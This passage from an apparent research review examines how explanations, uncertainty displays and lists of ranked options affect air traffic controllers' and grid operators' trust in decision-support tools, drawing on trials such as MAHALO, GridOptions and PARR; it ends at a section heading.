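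Whether a human and an AI do better together than the better of them does alone depends largely on which one that is. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. This may be because, as in the calculation for the two operators, a better tool gives fewer bad advisories to catch, so each rejection is more likely to replace a good solution with a worse one. The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan reports that combinations did better at creating content, while the losses were in making decisions, which is what operators do.

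These results undermine the common assumption that adding a human check to a good algorithm must improve the outcome, but they don't establish that controllers should stop overruling their tools. Averages of this kind usually weight all errors equally, whereas a controller may accept many slightly longer routes to prevent one loss of separation. People who are new to a task also have little knowledge that could improve the algorithm's output.

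People and algorithms can be more accurate together than either is alone when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their different mistakes tended to cancel out. A controller who sees the advisory before forming a view may lose some of this advantage, since they can adopt the advisory's mistakes.

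### Bringing trust back into line

One remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the advice. This kind of intervention is called cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among those that improved reliance, along with offering a second opinion. Showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect. Overall, seven of the experiments they reviewed reported an improvement, five reported harm and six found no clear effect. In a control room, deciding first would also use up some of the time the advisory was supposed to save, though this matters less to a grid operator planning for the next day.

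Another option is to tell people how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, and suggests that people may work better with AI when they receive this feedback along with explanations they can learn from. The experiments also differed in other ways, so whether feedback helps still needs to be tested directly.

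Feedback would help with the problem that an operator who stops using a tool never sees it improve. A control centre could use recorded traffic to simulate what would have happened if the controller had followed each rejected advisory, then review the results with the controller after the shift. It would need to do the same for accepted advisories, or controllers would learn only about their needless refusals and might become too ready to accept. The simulation should use the climb rates and winds recorded on the day, because using the tool's own predictions would repeat its mistakes and make bad advisories look good.

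## What explanations do to acceptance

Reviewing recorded traffic after a shift helps a controller next time, while an explanation comes with the advisory, early enough to affect the decision. A written explanation is one way to provide transparency, which is how far a tool shows what its output rests on and what it is going to do. The trial in the MAHALO project gave little support to the idea that transparency leads to understanding, acceptance and agreement. The researchers had started from that assumption, according to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project.

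### The MAHALO trial

Westin and colleagues expected explanations to help most when an advisory differed from what the controller would have done. They recruited 34 controllers and dropped two because of data errors, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italians averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedes 16.5.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios that each appeared six times in rotated form. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory. Personal advisories followed the individual controller's habits, and group advisories came from a network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advisories came from the algorithm described earlier, which did not take into account what controllers do. The researchers had wanted to train a separate network for each controller but had too little data, so they based each personal model on what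 was consistent across that controller's six attempts at each scenario.

The controllers returned four to six weeks later. A simulated agent did the routine work and advised a heading when it detected a conflict. There were two conflicts, one with paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Controllers saw each conflict nine times, once for each combination of the three kinds of advisory and the three displays. The first display showed a line alone, the second added a diagram, and the third also added a text explanation giving the closest point of approach that the advisory aimed for.

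Transparency had no significant effect on acceptance, agreement or understanding when averaged over all the advisories, though responses tended to be less favourable when the displays showed more detail.

The kind of advisory did matter, but controllers' favourite changed from one conflict to the next:

| Conflict | Advisories that controllers agreed with most | How far controllers changed the advised separation, on average |
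|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No consistent favourite | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | Most for optimised |

Optimised advisories did best in the Italian 68-degree conflict, where controllers generally accepted them unchanged. They did worst in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, where controllers often changed the heading slightly or turned the aircraft the other way. The advisories were very different because the researchers had given the algorithm different options in the two countries. In Italy it acted about 20 seconds into the run, with a turn of around 15 degrees and a tighter margin than most of the personal models used.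 In Sweden it waited more than a minute and a half and aimed for over 10 miles of separation, more than twice the usual minimum.

Keeping a wider margin between two aircraft requires a bigger turn. If they are 50 miles apart on a collision course and flying at the same speed, turning one by 15 degrees makes them pass about 6.5 miles apart, and passing 10.5 miles apart requires a turn of about 24 degrees. So Swedish controllers who reduced the margin may well have been improving the advisory, even by the algorithm's standard of keeping aircraft near their planned paths.

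The personal advisories did not always closely match the controllers' own solutions. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers who saw only the line rated the optimised advisory as more like their own solution than the personal one. Most had varied their choice of aircraft, direction of turn and separation over the six attempts, so the researchers had few habits to copy. According to CORDIS, the advisories also always moved one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. MAHALO is therefore weak evidence against the MUFASA finding that controllers accept more advisories that match their own solutions. It does show that matching a controller's solution is hard without replaying a recording of it.

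### How more detail can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues think the explanations had opposite effects on different controllers. A controller who sees only a line has to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass. When the display gives the distance, the controller can compare it with the margin they like to keep and easily see any mismatch.

The researchers grouped the controllers by the difference between their usual separation, measured in the first phase, and the optimised advisory's target separation.

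| Conflict | Separation the optimised advisory aimed for | Closer group's usual separation | Farther group's usual separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Within 2.3 miles of it | More than 2.5 miles from it |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | Within 1.0 mile | More than 1.1 miles |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Within 2.5 miles | More than 2.5 miles |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Within 2.7 miles | More than 2.9 miles |

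In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer group kept the advised separation, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles. The closer group also accepted more advice. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict with the fullest display, both groups reduced the separation, the closer group by 1.05 miles and the farther group by 3.24 miles.

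The Italian 68-degree conflict fits the proposed mechanism best. When the display showed only the line, the farther group agreed with the optimised advisory more than the closer group did. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, although this second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.094).

Opposite effects like these can leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose controllers accept any advisory they believe is within 2 miles of their preferred separation. From the line alone, they estimate the separation with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 2 miles). Controllers whose preference is 1 mile from the advised separation will accept about 62% of the time, and those 3 miles away about 30%. Once the display states the distance, these rates become 100% and 0%. If the two groups are the same size, overall acceptance rises only from 46% to 50%, even though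 the explanation has changed many individual decisions. If two-thirds of the controllers are 3 miles away, overall acceptance falls from 41% to 33%.

Each group had only seven or nine people, and the researchers formed the groups after noticing that controllers' usual separations fell into two clusters. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons between the groups, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the group whose usual separation was closer to the suggested one responded better. But three of the ten appeared with the line alone, when controllers could not read the separation off the screen. It seems fairly safe to conclude that controllers respond better to a margin like their own. It is less certain that explanations strengthen that effect, because the researchers compared the groups separately for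 each display and did not test whether the gap grew with more detail.

The text also described the advisory without arguing that it was better than what the controller would have done, so the trial doesn't show whether a good argument would persuade controllers. Westin and colleagues propose adding such an argument as the next step. In the project's guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) say that explanations are most needed when the tool and the controller would solve a conflict differently. If the mechanism is right, extra detail is also most likely to lead to a refusal in these cases.

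### Hawk and Falcon

Controllers can also understand a tool's reasoning and still think it is poor. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two programs run a simulated sector and commented aloud. Both programs come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

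Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. Falcon is an optimiser that plans for several aircraft together. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for that aircraft's most efficient plan, identifies the other aircraft in the way and the aircraft in the way of those, and then optimises the plans of the whole set.

Both displays had a scrolling list of recent clearances and highlighted the other aircraft that limited what a chosen aircraft could safely and efficiently do. Falcon's display also drew Falcon's plans as lines across the radar picture. Hawk has no plan beyond the next clearance, so controllers had to infer from the list whether it was behaving as if it had a longer plan.

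Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret", because the display also showed Falcon's plans for all the other flights.

The highlighting helped controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes. A controller called the difference "basically nothing". Controllers were also baffled that Hawk kept giving headings to flight AKK8, which could have gone back to its own navigation, and they called this "over controlling".

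Controllers withheld trust because the programs often fell short of what they considered good controlling, even when the behaviour was safe and they understood it. Repeated faults reduced trust further. One controller described becoming "a lot more negative" after a program failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft and then repeated the failure.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The controllers were watching the programs, not deciding whether to accept advisories, and they did not see a version without the highlighting, so the study cannot show how much the highlighting affected their trust. But it does show that explanations can help in a way that acceptance rates don't measure. A controller who sees that Hawk treats a 12-knot difference as a problem can tell the engineers which rule to change.

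### What controllers want to know, and when

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict. It proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then described eleven situations and asked whether the controllers would want an explanation in each. These seven give the range:

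| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Seeing different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | 4 |
| Doubting a system they have little experience with | 1, and 2 more on demand |
| Agreeing with the advisory | None, and 1 on demand |

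The eight controllers most often said they would need explanations for paperwork and talking to supervisors, which they tended to rank as the least important of the eleven situations. Five said they would not need one when they doubted a new system, although a developer might most hope that an explanation would help there. One reasoned that someone who already distrusts the system will be sceptical of its explanations too.

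The controllers were split on whether an explanation would help when they disagreed with an advisory. One said that after rejecting an advisory they would mostly have no use for the reasons. Others thought an explanation might reveal something they had missed, and one said it "could completely change" a decision. Half of the eight controllers were at least open to persuasion, but the exact counts mean little because the group was small and was imagining a system it had never used.

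*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, reports a similar view among Spanish controllers who used a prototype in a project called TAPAS. The prototype predicted conflicts ten minutes ahead and displayed the aircraft involved, the severity of the conflict and a ranked list of clearances. It did not explain how the algorithm had chosen the clearances. In a three-day simulation of sectors above Madrid, controllers said they had enough information. They mainly wanted to know which flights were involved, how long they had, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft could return to its planned route.

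These controllers also tended to accept clearances they would not have chosen themselves, as long as the clearances solved the conflict. This is evidence against a simple rule that controllers reject whatever differs from their own method.

TAPAS also tested a tool for traffic managers, who plan a day ahead and have more time to read. The tool could show the reasons for delaying a single flight as a decision tree. The managers found the explanations appropriate but thought much of the detail was unnecessary in daily work, though probably useful for training and certification. They already trust CASA, a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays, because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

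In both trials, people were more interested in seeing a solution's likely effect on the traffic than in reading the reasons for it. Valle and colleagues concluded that trust depends mainly on reliable solutions, and that one bad failure can quickly destroy it. They relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion, and the controllers had no version with fuller explanations to compare.

A trial in Toulouse did compare displays. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, worked with eleven experts, mostly instructors, and ten students about to finish their training. After watching a conflict develop for 45 seconds, participants saw a computed solution in one of three forms:

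- The "black box" showed only the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it could not.
- The storyboard set out the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a fallback in case the controller acted late.

Participants rated the black box as more acceptable than either explained version. All eleven experts preferred it in interviews, mainly because they could decide faster. Controllers also worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar. When the students were asked what they would use in future, six chose the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

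*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports brain activity recorded from what appear to be the same 21 people. A measure of mental workload was lower with the heat map than with the black box, for both experts and students. A second measure, meant to capture acceptance, did not differ significantly. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool, whichever display they saw.

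Cartocci and colleagues also report that people were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). They based this on whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found a significant preference for the black box (p = 0.033). If both analyses used the same answers, at least one has the direction wrong, so neither figure is safe to rely on. The interview findings are more consistent, since both papers report that the experts favoured the black box.

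The workload result does not depend on those two questions. But the researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately people resolved the conflicts, so it is unclear whether the heat map helped them make better decisions.

Controllers and developers largely agree about when to show detailed explanations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a timeline that lets a controller replay each conflict and see which strategy the software selected and how the aircraft's plan changed. The developers intend it for validation and reviews after an exercise, because this much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

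### Why pilots trusted an explained tool more

Explanations seem to have helped more in a NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots each played a ground operator who had to find new airports for six aircraft under time pressure. A planning tool recommended a runway for each aircraft. The plainest version showed the recommendation and basic facts such as the runway's length. Another version added the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, and the fullest also gave reasons based on the route, the approach and the landing.

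Pilots trusted the fullest version of the tool most and the plainest version least. They checked the weather reports or approach charts behind 62–65% of recommendations when they had no estimate, and 28–44% when they had one. Greater transparency did not significantly increase how often they followed the recommendations (p > 0.10), although the paper's abstract says that agreement rose. Agreement was already high, between 73% and 95%, which left little room for an increase.

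Neither this study nor MAHALO found that explanations reliably raised acceptance, so their results are closer than they first appear. The studies differ in how participants felt about the tool and how much they checked it, and differences between the two jobs may partly explain this.

The estimated chance of landing saved pilots from opening menus and looking up weather and charts for one airport after another, whereas a controller can already see a conflict on the radar. Pilots also all interpret the estimate the same way, because they all want a higher chance of landing. Controllers disagree about how much separation is best, so 10 miles can reassure one and seem wasteful to another.

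The pilots also had less of an established method to defend. Most said they have no general strategy for diversions because each case is different, and they were playing a role that does not yet exist. The MAHALO controllers were doing their own job and had solved the same conflicts by hand a few weeks earlier. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

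The study's most useful result may be that the estimate reduced pilots' searches for other airports only when the recommended landing was likely to succeed. When the landing had at least an 80% chance of success, pilots looked at alternatives 74% of the time without the estimate and about 38% of the time with it. When the chance was 65% or lower, they looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time in every version. Adding reasons to the estimate made little further difference to what they checked.

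This saving is worthwhile only if the estimate is right. In every scenario, the recommended runway was the best one by the tool's own calculation, so the study could not show whether pilots who check less would notice a bad recommendation.

### What an explanation should achieve

A pilot who learns that a landing has a 55% chance of success should look for a better option. If the goal were acceptance, an explanation that prompted this search would be a failure. CORDIS makes the same point with a thought experiment in which a tool works badly, so its explanations should make controllers agree with it less. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help operators make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding doesn't necessarily lead to more agreement.

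To test for this, researchers would have to include some wrong advisories and see whether explanations help operators reject them. Neither MAHALO nor the NASA study was designed to do that.

An explanation also has to address the operator's objection. Fennedy and colleagues argue that it should cover why the tool did not choose the alternative the controller had in mind. Suppose a tool advises a 24-degree turn that leaves 10.5 miles between two aircraft, and the controller would have turned 15 degrees and left 6.5. A display that shows only the 10.5 miles gives the controller a reason to refuse. If it also shows that strong winds could make the prediction wrong by 3 miles, the controller can see that the smaller turn might leave only 3.5 miles, and may decide the extra distance is worth flying. A controller who has just heard from several pilots that the wind has dropped can still refuse,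 and will know which risk the wider turn was meant to cover.

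## Showing several options and their trade-offs

A tool that explains why it did not choose the controller's preferred turn is already comparing two solutions. It could display both, or several more, with the consequences of each, and let the controller choose.

An operator who is given only one recommendation and dislikes it has to reject it and start again. A list of options can include the operator's own solution and show its trade-offs, and a controller who likes wide margins may then decide that they add too many miles. Operators can also choose from the list using information the software doesn't have. A grid operator who knows that a crew is working in one substation, for example, can skip the top plan and take the next. Over time, operators also learn what the tool's ranking depends on, for example by seeing the same plan drop down the list whenever the wind forecast rises.

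### Which options belong on the list

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If f₁ to fₖ are the quantities to minimise, option x dominates option y when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one. An option that no other option dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all Pareto-optimal options is the Pareto front.

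In the earlier example, two aircraft were in conflict and the controller could choose a slight turn, A, or a wider one, B. Suppose there is a third option, D (C already stands for the cost of a late correction).

| Option | Extra distance flown | Predicted closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 miles | 5.5 miles |
| B | 2.5 miles | 8.0 miles |
| D | 3.0 miles | 6.5 miles |

B dominates D because it is half a mile shorter and keeps the aircraft 1.5 miles farther apart. A does not dominate D, because it leaves a narrower gap. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both belong on the list. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much extra distance the added separation is worth.

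Whether one option dominates another depends on which objectives the designer included. If B takes the aircraft into the next sector and D does not, adding coordination as an objective makes D Pareto-optimal. A tool that deletes every dominated option may therefore delete the one the controller would have chosen.

### What a choice tells the designer

When a controller rejects A as a single advisory, the designer learns only that something was wrong with it. If the controller instead sees both options and chooses B, the designer learns that the controller considered 2.5 more miles of separation worth at least 1.5 extra miles of flying, an average of at least 0.6 miles of flying per extra mile of separation.

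Further choices narrow the range. Suppose the controller also turns down option E, which adds 5.5 miles and leaves the aircraft 10 miles apart. Moving from B to E would have added 3 miles of flying for 2 more miles of separation, or 1.5 miles of flying per mile of separation. If the most extra flying the controller would accept per mile of separation is constant, it lies between 0.6 and 1.5 miles, and the designer could put a figure from that range into the objective function.

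Controllers probably do not value every extra mile equally, because the first mile above the minimum protects against more prediction errors than the fourth. Their motive for picking B is also uncertain. They may distrust the prediction, see late corrections as a large enough burden to justify B (the break-even point in the earlier calculation), or want to stay clear of a third aircraft. Comparing choices made in strong and light winds would help distinguish these motives. If controllers choose B mainly when the wind is strong, they probably distrust the prediction.

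### How GridOptions builds its list

TenneT, the transmission system operator for the Netherlands and much of Germany, developed GridOptions to give its operators this kind of choice. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. The lines entering a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the network. A topology is one arrangement of all the substations, and a strategy sets the topology for each hour of the next day.

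The tool tries to keep five things low:

- the load on the lines when everything is working
- the load on the lines after the loss of any one element (the N-1 rule)
- the number of times the topology changes during the day
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching between one topology and the next

The last three measure how complicated a strategy is for the operators, and the NASA resolver gave little weight to that kind of difficulty.

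The software first estimates the power flows in every hour of the forecast for every permitted topology with at most three couplers open. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits the longest and makes sure each hour has several to choose from.

The software then links topologies into strategies. It treats each topology in each hour as a point on a map, and scores each move to a point in the next hour with a weighted sum of the objectives. The route through the day with the lowest total score is a strategy, which the software finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Because nobody has fixed how much each objective matters, the software draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best few routes for each set.

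A made-up example with three hours and two topologies shows how the weights change the answer. The grid starts in its default topology, and each topology change counts as much as a certain number of percentage points of line loading.

| Strategy | Worst loading in each hour | Total | Changes | Cost at 4 points per change | Cost at 10 points per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default throughout | 80%, 98%, 80% | 258 | 0 | 258 | 258 |
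| Alternative in the second hour only | 80%, 85%, 80% | 245 | 2 | 253 | 265 |
| Alternative throughout | 84%, 85%, 84% | 253 | 1 | 257 | 263 |

Switching for one hour and then back is the best strategy when the penalty per change is small, and the default is best when it is large. Using the alternative throughout is also Pareto-optimal, since no other strategy has both a lower total and fewer changes. But it is never the best, because it beats the default only if the penalty is below 5 points per change and beats the one-hour switch only if the penalty is above 8.

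A search that kept only the top-scoring route for each set of weights would therefore miss this strategy, no matter how many sets it tried. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several routes for each set and adding every topology that can stay in place all day.

Another team at TenneT and elsewhere has since found a way to calculate the whole Pareto front. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, treat consecutive hours with the same topology as one block, which leaves far fewer combinations to check. Once the power flows were available, their method took less than three minutes for a heavily congested day. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeatedly varying and combining them, missed some plans with few changes and no overloads that their method found. They did not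 compare their method with GridOptions. They used simplified power flows and treated the forecast as exact, so operators would still have to check the plans.

GridOptions then has far more strategies than anyone could read, so it clusters those that switch between the same topologies, regardless of timing. It groups the clusters by the substations involved, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy on each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest changes. That leaves 20 to 30 strategies for the day, and the power-system software the operators already use checks each one in full.

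The operator sees the strategies in a table beside the default, which keeps every coupler closed. Operators prefer the default when it is feasible. For each hour, the table shows the worst line loading, in yellow or red if it passes a threshold, as well as how many couplers are open and how many substations need to change. On one day the default broke the N-1 rule for many hours, while a strategy that switched two substations in the morning removed all but one of the overloads. An operator who wanted to keep the default could see in the table which hours would be overloaded.

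### Why the options should differ

Twenty variations on one good plan would all score well, but the same problem would rule them all out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that operators cannot use a given substation tomorrow, and that problems at different substations are independent. Five plans that all depend on one substation would leave the operators without a usable plan 10% of the time, while two plans that depend on different substations would do so only 1% of the time.

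Grid optimisers omit many constraints that could rule out a plan. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching measures and finds that the usual kind of optimiser can directly include only four. The other ten include staff availability, wear on the switches, the order of switching and procedures for restoring power after a blackout.

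Respecting these constraints may make a plan only slightly worse. In a test case by Gardner and colleagues, the optimiser's 12-hour plan needed 76 switching measures and alternated between two topologies for the last seven hours. Keeping either topology for all seven hours worsened the objective function by at most 0.5%, whereas allowing topology changes had improved it by 47%. An operator shown only the optimal plan would probably have rejected it, and might not have realised that a much simpler one was almost as good.

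Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, deliberately search for solutions that use different combinations of switches and cost at most 5% more than the cheapest one. On a standard test grid, most of these alternatives did better than the cheapest solution on a measure that penalises heavily loaded lines, although the method did not optimise for that measure.

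Few or none of the alternatives did better on two other measures: how far the topology departs from normal and whether operators could carry out the switching in a workable order. Variety alone may not produce what the operator needs, so Bannmüller and colleagues ranked the alternatives and used the ten best to guide a second search, which typically gave better results on the measures they plotted. They ranked the alternatives with formulas, but in practice operators would do the ranking, and they may be less consistent.

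### GridOptions in the control room

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Task success averaged 90 out of 100, and trust averaged 69, which the researchers call moderate. Three of the eight then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 92 and its workload at zero.

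The recordings show that those three operators worked in a sensible order. They looked at the default first, found the overloaded hours and then the overloaded lines, and only then opened the alternatives, so they understood the problem before they saw any solution to it.

The scores are evidence that senior operators can navigate the display. The tasks tested whether they took the right steps, and gave little evidence of whether they would choose a good plan. The trust questionnaire was mostly about AI support tools in general, and the researchers chose two of the three usability raters because they did so well on the tasks.

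None of the test situations included poor advice, so nobody knows whether comparing options helps these operators catch it. Viebahn and colleagues also leave open whether using the tool builds trust in people who start with little. The operators had no single-recommendation version to compare it with, so even perfect scores could not be attributed to the list of options.

### The case for evidence instead of advice

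The developers describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", a term from Miller's paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision-support tools recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller proposes tools that instead help people find the plausible options and give evidence for and against each, without choosing one. A medical tool of this kind might point to two likely diseases and let the doctor examine the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

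Miller's argument is based on how experienced people tend to make decisions. They quickly narrow the options by intuition, then look for the strengths and weaknesses of those that remain. A recommendation skips this process and gives only a result, so people either resist it or accept it without much thought. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) attributes both reactions to a loss of control, which can lead to algorithm aversion or, worse, over-reliance.

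Evaluative support takes more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests that the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate, somebody is accountable and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. By these criteria, planning tomorrow's grid is a good candidate for evaluative support. Air traffic control meets the conditions on stakes and accountability, but controllers often don't have time to explore.

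Evidence from controlled experiments is mixed. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people in Germany twenty facts about each of four strangers and asked how likely each stranger was to earn more than the median income. Some participants worked alone, and others had help from a statistical model. Their score was the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

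| Help from the model | Average score | Average time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| A recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The last row is closest to Miller's proposal and has the worst score. The differences in score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154), but the extra time was real. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence for all four strangers.

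Kornowicz cites an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) that had the opposite result. People sorted houses into three price bands, and those who saw evidence for each band made better decisions than those who received a recommendation, and took no longer. The display showed some of the evidence from the start, which may be why people used it.

Neither result transfers easily to a control room. The participants were lay people answering questions with one right answer, and in Kornowicz's experiment the model was hardly better than the people using it. An operator choosing between two workable plans must instead decide how much of one benefit to give up for another.

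### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran a more realistic comparison with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose a diversion airport in three situations. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the tool, all of which showed a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. The first version had no AI. The second ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third made no recommendations but marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, starting in normal flight. The fourth did the same, and added recommendations once there was an emergency.

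In the final situation, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing. The tool's top choice was Hanover, which looked sensible, but the tool had no traffic data and other diverted flights were filling the airport. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version of the tool | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
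| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. A gap as large as the one between 6 and 3 would arise by chance about three times in ten, so the trial only weakly supports the idea that hints protect against over-reliance.

The recommendation version marked up to three airports and also showed the rest, so this test did not compare one option against several. It does show that offering several options does not guarantee independent thought. The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

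When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073). Many had used the hints to prepare a plan during normal flight, and the recommendation then confirmed it. Pilots who first saw a recommendation in the emergency had to check it from scratch.

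In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots valued the quick overview of information most. They disagreed about the recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

### Ranked solutions in air traffic control

Air traffic researchers built tools that offered several ranked solutions long before the term "evaluative AI" existed. PARR, which the American research organisation MITRE developed in the 1990s, searched for ways to avoid a conflict by passing above, below, to the left or to the right of it, or by changing speed. According to *Enhanced Trial Planning and Problem Resolution Tools to Support Free Flight Operations* (Kirk, 2000), it could offer up to five solutions for each aircraft, or ten for a pair. Each was a complete plan that avoided all other known traffic for 20 minutes and brought the aircraft back to its route.

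PARR ranked the solutions with a weighted score that included the effect on arrival time, the number of flight levels changed and which sector controlled the aircraft. MITRE also tried a simpler display that coloured the entries in the controllers' ordinary altitude, speed and route menus, so they could see at a glance which were free of conflicts.

Several working controllers tried PARR in the laboratory. Kirk reports that it reduced manoeuvres and workload, and that it showed controllers when a large manoeuvre was necessary because smaller ones did not work. A single recommendation cannot easily show this, and a controller who sees only a 30-degree turn may think it excessive without knowing that 10 and 20 degrees both fail. Kirk's findings were preliminary observations by the tool's own developers, without a comparison group.

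PARR never reached the control room in that form. MITRE added it to a prototype planning tool in 1998, but according to Hah and colleagues, the FAA left it out of the version installed in its 20 en-route centres. Controllers using that version had to test their own solutions one at a time until one worked. PARR's successor was the tool that ranked a wrong altitude first for flight SWA576. Most of the twelve controllers who tried the successor thought it contained too much information. Three of them wanted it only on the planning desk, and Kirk's controllers had also thought PARR suited problems further in the future.

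In Europe, CORA worked in a similar way. Flynn and Kauppinen (2003) explain that it looked for the smallest workable change of heading, level or speed, built a set of solutions around each, and displayed the best of each kind. A "quality index" ranked the solutions. The measures under consideration included the length of the route, the closest point of approach, and the number of clearances and amount of coordination required, which add to the controller's work.

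EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) compared three designs with ten controllers, six of them active, who had almost 19 years of experience on average:

- In the user-driven design, the controller asked for solutions and saw the best five.
- In the collaborative design, the tool calculated solutions without being asked and signalled that they were ready, and the controller could open the best five.
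- In the automatic design, the tool displayed only the best solution and carried it out at a set time unless the controller rejected it.

Seven controllers preferred the collaborative design, three the user-driven one and none the automatic one. They may have objected to the automatic design because it acted by itself, not because they wanted several options rather than one. After each exercise, the controllers rated how well they and the tool worked together, and these ratings did not differ reliably between the designs. EUROCONTROL suggests that the controllers may not have been able to tell the designs apart, or that their stated preferences were political.

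More recent European work has combined such lists with tools that let controllers test their own ideas ("what if") and see which other clearances are available ("what else"). SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* reports better traffic awareness and wider separation margins. Controllers tried these tools together with new planning procedures, so the improvements may not be due to the options.

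### How many options there is time for

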